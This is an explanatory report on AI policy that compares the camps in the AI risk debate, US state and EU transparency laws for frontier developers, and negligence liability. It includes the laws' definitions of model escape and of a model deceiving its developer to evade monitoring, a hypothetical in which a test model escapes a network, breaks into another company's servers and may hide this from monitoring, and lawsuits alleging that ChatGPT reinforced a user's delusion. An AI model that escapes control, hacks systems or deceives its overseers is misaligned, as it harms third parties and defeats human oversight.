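# Transparency and Liability as Common Ground in AI Policy

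## The camps in the AI risk debate and the two measures they share

AI policy consists of the laws and government actions that address the benefits and harms of artificial intelligence (AI). *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number of the year before, and enacted almost 150 of them. The bills cover issues as different as faked images, biased decision-making software and AI systems that escape human control.

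People whose forecasts for AI range from human extinction to steady economic growth often endorse the same two measures, transparency rules and liability. A transparency rule is a legal duty to disclose information about an AI model (the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot), its risks, its safeguards or its incidents. The disclosure may go to the public, a regulator or an auditor. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused.

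### Four positions on AI risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Those who fear it from AI expect companies to build superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, before anyone knows how to give it safe goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established member of this camp, argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity, either directly or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared the manifestos of three camps in *The Stories We Govern By* and found that MIRI called for international action to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks superintelligence is probably only a few years away. He argues for a verified deal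 between the United States and China to slow down and to develop AI in the open, in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

A second camp gives priority to the harms AI already causes. For years, American judges have used a program called COMPAS to assess risk in criminal sentencing, despite concerns about racial bias. The company Clearview AI collected billions of images from sites such as Facebook for its face-recognition database, and by 2023 US police had run nearly a million searches on it, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. People in this camp think AI reproduces and amplifies old inequalities in such cases. Oldenburg and Papyshev used the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) as the text representing this camp. DAIR wants marginalised communities to help shape technology and to be able to refuse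 a harmful system even where engineers could build it. Many in the camp regard talk of extinction as hype, and some suspect companies of using it to distract from the damage their products do now.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a third position. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. AI methods may improve fast, but they won't do much good until someone turns them into products and organisations change how they work. Electricity barely showed in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only after owners redesigned their factories around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases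 in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about people and organisations using AI for their own ends, and they want societies to become better at absorbing shocks. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few companies because they think this would make matters worse.

The fourth camp opposes new regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote its best-known text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), in which he presents technology as the answer to every material problem and regulation as an obstacle to it. Arnold and Toner (2024) note in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that the manifesto lists existential risk and tech ethics among the entries under the heading "The Enemy". Others argue more modestly that safety rules would slow innovation and help China, and that legislators should wait until they see actual harm. Commercial interest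 explains only some of this opposition. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on severe risks from the most capable models, included scholars who thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority based on unconvincing arguments.

These four groups are a simplification, and many people belong to none of them or to more than one. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace the habit of sorting people into two camps to quarrels such as the one over an open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and angry replies from researchers who thought it neglected existing harms. Bristow and colleagues accept that the two sides differ over how likely an uncontrollable AI is. But people also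 disagree about open models, how much power AI companies should hold and whether anyone can steer the technology at all, and they combine these views in many ways. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, instead sorts national security specialists by how soon they expect disruption. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their view of AI as a mere tool but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, for nearly the opposite reasons.

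### Rules before harm and rules after it

Lawyers distinguish *ex ante* rules, which aim to prevent harm, from *ex post* rules, which respond after it has happened. Licences and compulsory tests before release are *ex ante* rules. Prevention matters most when damage is irreversible or happens too fast to remedy, but it requires lawmakers to predict what will go wrong, which is hard with a technology that has so many uses. *Ex post* rules let lawmakers learn from real cases. But Curl and Rozenshtein point out that victims suffer the harm first and must then seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain.

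An invented example shows where transparency and liability fit. A pharmacy chain's website has a chatbot that runs on a model that another company trained. A customer asks whether she can take her new allergy tablets with a painkiller, and the chatbot says she can. The combination makes her faint while driving, and she breaks an arm.

The company that trained the model is the developer. The pharmacy is the deployer, meaning the company or person that uses a model in a product, service or task. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own models.

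A transparency rule might require the developer to publish, before release, how it tests its models for dangerous medical advice. It might also require one of the companies to report the accident to a regulator. So a transparency rule can work on either side of the harm, but it does not pay for the customer's arm. For that she needs liability, which comes in two main forms:

- Under negligence, she must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care. Perhaps the pharmacy never tried the chatbot on common combinations of medicines. If both companies tested carefully and the mistake slipped through anyway, she gets nothing.
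- Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm regardless of how much care it took. She still has to show that the chatbot's answer caused her accident.

Liability is partly an *ex post* rule, since a court awards money only after someone gets hurt. It also works in advance, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore class it as a mixture of prevention and response.

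The two measures also help each other. The customer can hardly prove carelessness if she cannot find out what the companies tested. A commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, makes a similar point about the companies. The developer and the pharmacy can agree by contract which of them will pay for accidents, but they can do so efficiently only when both have full information. The commentary makes an exception for harm to third parties. If the customer's car hit a cyclist, the cyclist would have no contract with anyone, so the law would have to decide who owes him what.

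### Agreement on measures without agreement on reasons

Constitutional lawyers use the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for a settlement in which people accept the same rule for different reasons. Such agreements are useful when a dispute won't be resolved soon but some practical matter can't wait. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a common example. In AI policy, someone who fears biased hiring software and someone who fears extinction can both vote for compulsory audits without first persuading each other.

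Such agreements can break without warning because the parties have never worked out how far they agree. The parties can also settle on a principle so broad that it commits nobody to anything, as when people all endorse "responsible AI" but mean different duties by it.

The second weakness makes it important to ask exactly what people agree on. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, published by the research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for common ground in two broad conditions that humanity must meet to benefit from AI. People must keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI, and relations between rival powers must stay stable enough to make that possible. Members of several camps could accept both conditions, but a legislator would need a good deal of further argument to turn either into a duty on a company.

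In an August 2024 article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) addressed two camps that they called, for want of better words, "doomers" and "ethicists". They argued that both camps wanted regulation but were helping industry lobbyists by fighting each other. Tech Policy Press's *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* contains much the same complaint about quarrels between "safetyists and skeptics".

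Arnold and Toner listed measures that each side could support on its own terms. The first two would strengthen the state. Government needs more staff who understand AI, they argued, and it needs better science for measuring what AI systems can do, since companies can pick whichever test results flatter them. The next three concern what outsiders can learn about a company:

- Third-party audits, in which a body that the developer does not control checks its claims and practices. Arnold and Toner suggested that federal agencies could require an auditor's certificate for at least some of the AI systems they buy, and that a public board could oversee the auditors, as one already does for firms that audit the accounts of public companies.
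- Incident tracking, through a public system with government money and powers of investigation behind it. At the time volunteers were compiling some of the public reports.
- Disclosure of matters such as training data, internal test results and the way a company manages risk.

Their last item was a clear allocation of liability. They drew the argument from computer security, where decades of uncertainty over who pays for faulty software had left no one with a strong incentive to make it safe.

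Audits, incident tracking and disclosure all move information out of the company, so the word "transparency" covers them well enough. Liability moves money, so it is a separate category. "Transparency and liability" is thus a summary of lists like this one. Arnold and Toner did not single out the pair, and it excludes their first two items because those place duties on government rather than on companies.

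They wrote that both camps seemed to agree "in broad strokes" that developers of "unreasonably risky or harmful AI" should be liable for the damage. This principle is close to negligence if "unreasonably" modifies both "risky" and "harmful", but close to strict liability if harm alone is enough. A bill has to choose between these readings, and the agreement does not settle which. In the pharmacy example, the customer's compensation may depend on that choice.

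### More support for transparency than for liability

Arnold and Toner spoke to two camps that already wanted regulation. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* represent a different pair. In November 2025, contributors to both published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, had brought the group together after a two-day workshop at CSET that July. The participants had looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

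Their long-range forecasts remained far apart. Kokotajlo gave 2030 as his median date for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, faster and cheaper. His co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave 2035 and 2033, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

None of the essay's eleven points is about liability, and the first five are mostly predictions. The eighth is about transparency, auditing and reporting. It argues that the law should require developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) to be open about their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate systems during and at the end of training, and that developers should publish detailed reports on why they consider their systems safe. The essay also calls for stronger protection for whistleblowers and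 legal protection for outside researchers. The eleventh point warns against secrecy. If AI began to improve rapidly inside a company and nobody outside knew, oversight would be impossible, so the public should learn quickly about capabilities, control techniques and safety incidents.

That silence is weak evidence of opposition. A joint essay includes only what all its authors accept, so one person's doubts can keep a subject out, and this essay was not meant as a full legislative programme. Narayanan and Kapoor did have doubts about liability, however. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they called transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk. They thought liability better suited to AI than rules that depend on predicting harm, but they saw "important limitations" because the cause of a harm is often uncertain and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development.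 Their examples of "no regret" policies, which should help however AI develops, include transparency requirements and the reporting of harmful events, but not liability.

The same gap appears in an earlier joint proposal. Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball had disagreed about SB 1047, and in October 2024, shortly after California's governor vetoed the bill, they published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, which is also on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation. They asked developers to do three things:

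- tell the public when a model first reaches a major new capability
- publish the goals and principles they train models to follow
- publish their reasons for believing that a model will not cause a catastrophe.

Their fourth measure was whistleblower protection, and they left out liability. They chose transparency partly because it was "more likely to gain widespread support" than other regulation. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes both men as part of a growing coalition for transparency, along with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

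Curl and Rozenshtein likewise rank transparency among the least controversial ways to regulate developers. They cite both Bengio, who has warned of existential risk, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who told the US Senate in 2023 that fears of extinction were "sensationalist" but in the same statement urged Congress to mandate transparency. There is less evidence that liability is common ground. Arnold and Toner describe agreement "in broad strokes", but between two camps that both already wanted AI regulated.

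## What transparency laws require of AI developers

Four laws impose transparency duties on particular AI companies. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although two of the Illinois law's main duties start a year later. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice helps them comply.

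The three state laws share much of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in those states as well as elsewhere.

### Who must disclose, and about which risks

The California statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same figures.

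All three laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. A model would have to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to involve one of the following:

- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
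- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

These laws would do little for the customer whose pharmacy chatbot gave her bad advice. One broken arm is far below the threshold, and a pharmacy that only deploys someone else's model has no duties under them. Their definitions cover worries about extinction or mass casualties much better than worries about biased or careless products.

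The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes two tiers of duty in the EU. Every developer of a general-purpose model (a "provider" in the Act) must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Models pose what the Act calls systemic risk if they are very capable or have a significant impact on the European market. Their developers must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. *EU AI Act*, an online guide to these articles, gives the computing threshold for systemic risk as 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American figure, so the EU's rules can reach models that the state laws do not cover.

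### Publishing a safety framework

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. Among them are:

- the thresholds it uses to decide that a model could be dangerous
- the safeguards it applies above those thresholds
- how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
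- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it
- how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get round human oversight.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore weaken a commitment as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

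The California and New York laws differ slightly in wording, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' frameworks as identical. The final version of RAISE, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each matter, while California requires only a description of how the company approaches it. New York's officials could use the words "in detail" to challenge a company's vague framework. Illinois follows California's wording, but its requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028.

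In all three states, the developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the full version for five years, though SB 53 does not require it to send that version to anyone.

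The EU reaches a similar result through its Code of Practice. Developers of systemic-risk models who sign it commit to a framework that covers risk assessment and mitigation.

### Publishing a report with each new model

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to include only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also describe how far outside evaluators took part and what else they did to follow their framework. A company can put all this in its system card or model card, which many developers already publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, to make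 claims easier to check.

A summary lets the company choose much of what it discloses. For example, it could report that it tested whether the model helps with biological weapons and that the result was below the company's own threshold, without publishing the test questions. But the laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

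A developer has to publish these reports only when it releases a model, not when it keeps the model for its own use. A large developer must instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule, while in New York state officials have to agree to it. The summaries are confidential. In SB 53 this was a late change, and an earlier version would have made such assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

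Under the state laws, officials might learn of rapid progress inside a company from a quarterly summary, but the public would not. The joint essay in Asterisk recommended informing the public.

In Europe, too, the most detailed information goes to officials. Developers must give the technical documentation to the AI Office (the Commission's body for AI) and national authorities when they request it. Companies that build products on a model also receive information about it, and the public gets the training summary.

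### Reporting incidents

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of these events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

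Deception of the developer is the only item on this list that covers near misses, so a theft of model weights is not included if nobody is injured.

California requires frontier developers to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if its own investigation is unfinished. New York also allows 72 hours, but its law gives two starting points, a reasonable belief or the developer's own determination that an incident has occurred, and does not specify which applies if they fall on different days. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

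Journalists and the public can't obtain these reports through state public-records laws. California's legislature said that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials will instead publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Few companies train models this large, so officials may have to keep these publications vague to prevent readers from guessing which company had an incident.

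Officials may share the reports within government. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share them through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*, requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

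### Submitting to audits

Of the three states, only Illinois requires a third-party audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large if that is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

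The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. The state agency and the Attorney General can request access to the report, but the developer is allowed to redact it for them too.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois act's audit requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor must check whether a developer has met its duties to publish and follow a framework and to report on its models. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe.

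An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required annual audits from 2030, giving the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires developers only to describe how they use third parties.

In New York, a bill to add annual audits to the RAISE Act was still in committee in November 2026. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* reproduces the bill and a memo in which its sponsor complains that RAISE has no mechanism to verify that companies follow their plans. The bill goes further than Illinois because it would require developers to use state-accredited auditors from 2029 and would let officials inspect the unredacted report. New York will have some outside scrutiny even if the bill fails. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will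 independently evaluate advanced systems and help the state review companies' submitted frameworks.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees may know of a problem long before an auditor or an official does. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

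If a retaliation case goes to court, the employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it a monthly update. Officers and directors see the disclosures every quarter, except for any officer or director whom the employee has accused.

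The protection does not cover an employee who goes to a newspaper. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, and engineers outside safety roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has broader protections, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It protects safety staff in a similar way and also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for reporting violations in good faith. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

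### The four laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Since 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
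| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public | Through the voluntary Code |
| Report with a new model | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable summaries | Documentation for officials on request; public training summary |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | "Without undue delay" |
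| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Annual third-party audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
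| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the office for failure to register | Attorney General | European Commission |

The Illinois penalties come from Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, and the EU's are in Article 101 of the AI Act. The American penalties are small, since one million dollars is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. California's legislature reduced the maximum from $10 million before it passed SB 53. In California and New York, these penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents.

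Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 and replaced it with a final version in March 2026, before the first took effect. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the final version adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds. That version also lets the new office, DIGIT, make rules, so New York may add reporting duties without a new statute. Large developers must register with DIGIT every two years and share its costs. In Illinois, the House passed the Senate's final text without amendment. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

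### An example: a model enters another company's systems

Suppose that in February 2027 a large developer is testing an unreleased frontier model on computer security tasks inside a closed network. An engineer discovers that the model has escaped the network, broken into another company's servers and copied some files. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to a few hundred thousand dollars.

Whether the state laws require an incident report depends on how the model got out. No one has stolen the developer's weights, there are no injuries, and the damage is far below $1 billion. If the model simply found an internet connection that the engineers had overlooked, none of the three states appears to require a report, although many people would expect the law to.

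If the model hid its activity from the developer's monitoring software, that deception may count as a critical safety incident. The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit such deception, and this one was about breaking into computers. The developer would have a better defence in arguing that a minor break-in does not show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statutes don't explain how to measure that increase.

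If the developer accepts that the incident counts, it must report to Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours and to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If New York's law applies, it must also report to DIGIT within 72 hours. That law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it may not cover an unreleased model that the company built and tested elsewhere. If the servers had belonged to a hospital and kept patients' equipment running, the 24-hour deadline could apply in all three states.

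These reports would go to officials, not the public. At most, the public would learn that some developer had had such an incident, from an anonymised annual publication released no earlier than January 2028. The incident provisions do not require the developer to warn the company whose servers the model entered, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, might.

Even without an incident report, the break-in could appear in the developer's next confidential summary of risks from internal use. A safety team member who thought the company was concealing a serious danger could also report it to California's Attorney General.

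The duty to report is less certain in the EU. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, and a few copied files may not qualify. Article 55 does require developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, but the Act is harder to apply to a model that the developer has never offered in Europe. If the duty applied, Article 55 would require the developer to tell the AI Office without undue delay, but not to tell the public.

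### What the laws leave developers to decide

The state laws require a developer to publish its plan and follow it, but they do not set an acceptable level of risk. One company might withhold any model that could help a biology student make a weapon, while another might withhold a model only if it could help a team of experts make one. Both would comply with SB 53 if they published their thresholds and kept to them.

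These laws also do not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A company whose assessment found a serious catastrophic risk could still release the model if its framework allowed this and its report described the result honestly. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, writing that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". The act does not define due care or penalise a lack of it.

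This approach can reward vagueness. The Attorney General can more easily enforce a developer's promise to use specific tests and safeguards than a promise to "consider appropriate measures." The framework has to cover all ten matters, so a developer can't leave out an awkward subject, but the statute does little to prevent a vague or superficial answer.

States could go beyond disclosure and regulate how companies build or run their AI systems. New York's governor said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

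The EU already goes further than the states. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a company could follow its published plan and still break the law because the plan was inadequate. The Act doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk either, but it lets the Commission question the developer's judgement.

The Code of Practice spells out this duty in more detail. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared and the AI Office published in final form in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is for the few whose models pose systemic risk. CSET considers that the safety chapter sets a minimum standard of risk management "far beyond current industry practices". Developers that choose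 not to sign can show that they comply in other ways, but CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty.

### Disclosure to people affected by AI products

People who prioritize existing harms often want other information, such as whose work or personal data was used to train a model and whether a machine is involved in a conversation or decision. The frontier laws in the three states do not require these disclosures, but other rules require some of them.

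The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* describes a separate state law on training data. The law requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train any generative AI system released since the start of 2022 if they make the system available to Californians. An illustrator could use this documentation to find out whether a developer had used a collection that included her work, if the description was specific enough.

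New York requires operators of AI companions, chatbots that people use for company, to remind users regularly that they are talking to a bot. Operators must also make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another New York law, effective June 2027, restricts emotionally manipulative or sycophantic responses to minors, so it regulates what the product does as well as what the company discloses.

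Such notices have modest uses. The pharmacy's customer probably knew she was talking to a chatbot, but this did not help her judge the advice about her tablets. She also cannot sue the developer for breaking the frontier laws, because New York and Illinois rule out private claims and only the Attorney General can seek penalties in California. The statutes do not change her other legal rights, so any compensation would have to come through ordinary liability law.

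## What liability law requires of AI developers and deployers

The pharmacy's customer would have to rely on tort law, which governs when one person must compensate another for harm. In the United States, judges have developed most of it case by case, and it differs from state to state. It applies to AI companies without any new statute, but courts developed its main tests in cases about barges, cars and medicines.

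### Proving negligence

A plaintiff who claims negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty, that the breach caused her harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. She must show that each of these is more likely true than not.

The customer can easily show that the pharmacy owed her a duty, because it invited her to ask about medicines and could foresee that a wrong answer might injure her. The developer is more remote from her, since it trained a model for general use and may not know what the pharmacy does with it.

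Duties to people who never used the product are even harder to determine. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the federal suit continue alongside the state suit. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged harm to others was a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm. He did not rule on whether OpenAI owed Adams a duty.

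Breach means a failure to take reasonable care, and the next part of this section deals with how courts measure it.

To prove causation, the customer must first show that she would not have had the accident if the company had been careful. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and companies update them often, so she may be unable to reproduce the answer a month later. She needs a record of the conversation and of which model version gave the answer, both of which the companies are likely to have. She must also show that the tests they skipped would have caught this combination of medicines.

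The link between carelessness and harm must also be close enough that the defendant could have foreseen harm of that type. This is hard to establish for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human supervision. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that agents produce outcomes their developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate. A defendant can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, or that a person's own decision came between the AI's output and the injury.

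Sometimes a victim can't identify the model that was used, for example when a scammer clones a voice for a phone call. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) examines whether existing doctrines, including market share liability, can deal with AI. Under market share liability, each manufacturer pays in proportion to its share of the market. California's highest court adopted it in 1980 for a drug that many companies had sold in the same form. AI models differ from one another much more than those pills did, so it would be harder to justify charging every developer for one model's mistake.

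In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a new car's brakes fail on a dry road, a jury may infer a defect without anyone finding the faulty part. A similar inference in negligence would help plaintiffs who can show that a model behaved badly but can't explain why.

The last element, damage, is easy to show for a physical injury such as a broken arm, but courts are more reluctant to compensate purely emotional or financial losses. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because state law required a physical injury for product liability, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Ramakrishnan proposes widening the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model's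 behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. This might help people defrauded or harassed by a chatbot.

### The Hand formula

Care is reasonable if a sensible person in the defendant's position would have taken it. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge with nobody on board had broken loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sunk. The court had to decide whether the owner should have kept an attendant on it. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A defendant who omits the precaution is negligent if

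B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the right-hand side should include only the harm that the precaution would prevent.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers 2 million questions a year, and one answer in 100,000 leads to an injury, at an average cost of $30,000. That makes 20 injuries and $600,000 of harm a year. Connecting the chatbot to a database of drug interactions would cost $200,000 a year and prevent 15 of those injuries, or $450,000 of harm. Because the database would prevent more harm than it costs, a pharmacy that did without it would be negligent.

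The pharmacy could also pay a pharmacist to check every answer. At $2 an answer, this would cost $4 million and prevent the remaining five injuries, which cost $150,000 in total, so the formula does not require it. Five people a year will therefore get hurt even though the pharmacy has been as careful as the law requires, and under negligence they bear the cost themselves.

These figures are invented, but a pharmacy could estimate real ones from its records. A developer has no such records for a disaster that has never happened. For example, $5 million of extra testing might remove the risk of a new model causing $100 billion of damage. If the probability of that damage is one in a thousand, the expected harm is $100 million and the developer should pay for the tests. If it is one in a million, the expected harm is $100,000 and the tests aren't worth the money. People in different camps could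 therefore agree on the formula and still disagree about whether a developer who skipped the tests was negligent. Whether any company could pay $100 billion in compensation is a separate question.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Jurors usually consider what a reasonable company would have done, and they may hear evidence about technical standards and what competitors do. But under a doctrine called negligence per se, a defendant who breaks a law meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred is presumed or deemed to have been careless, depending on the state. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four suits against OpenAI that use this doctrine, all alleging that the company violated California's criminal law against deliberately encouraging or aiding a suicide.

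### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prohibits the defence that a model acted on its own and that nobody is therefore responsible. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the AI, so it covers both the developer and the pharmacy.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), the reason for the bill is that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, and courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame.

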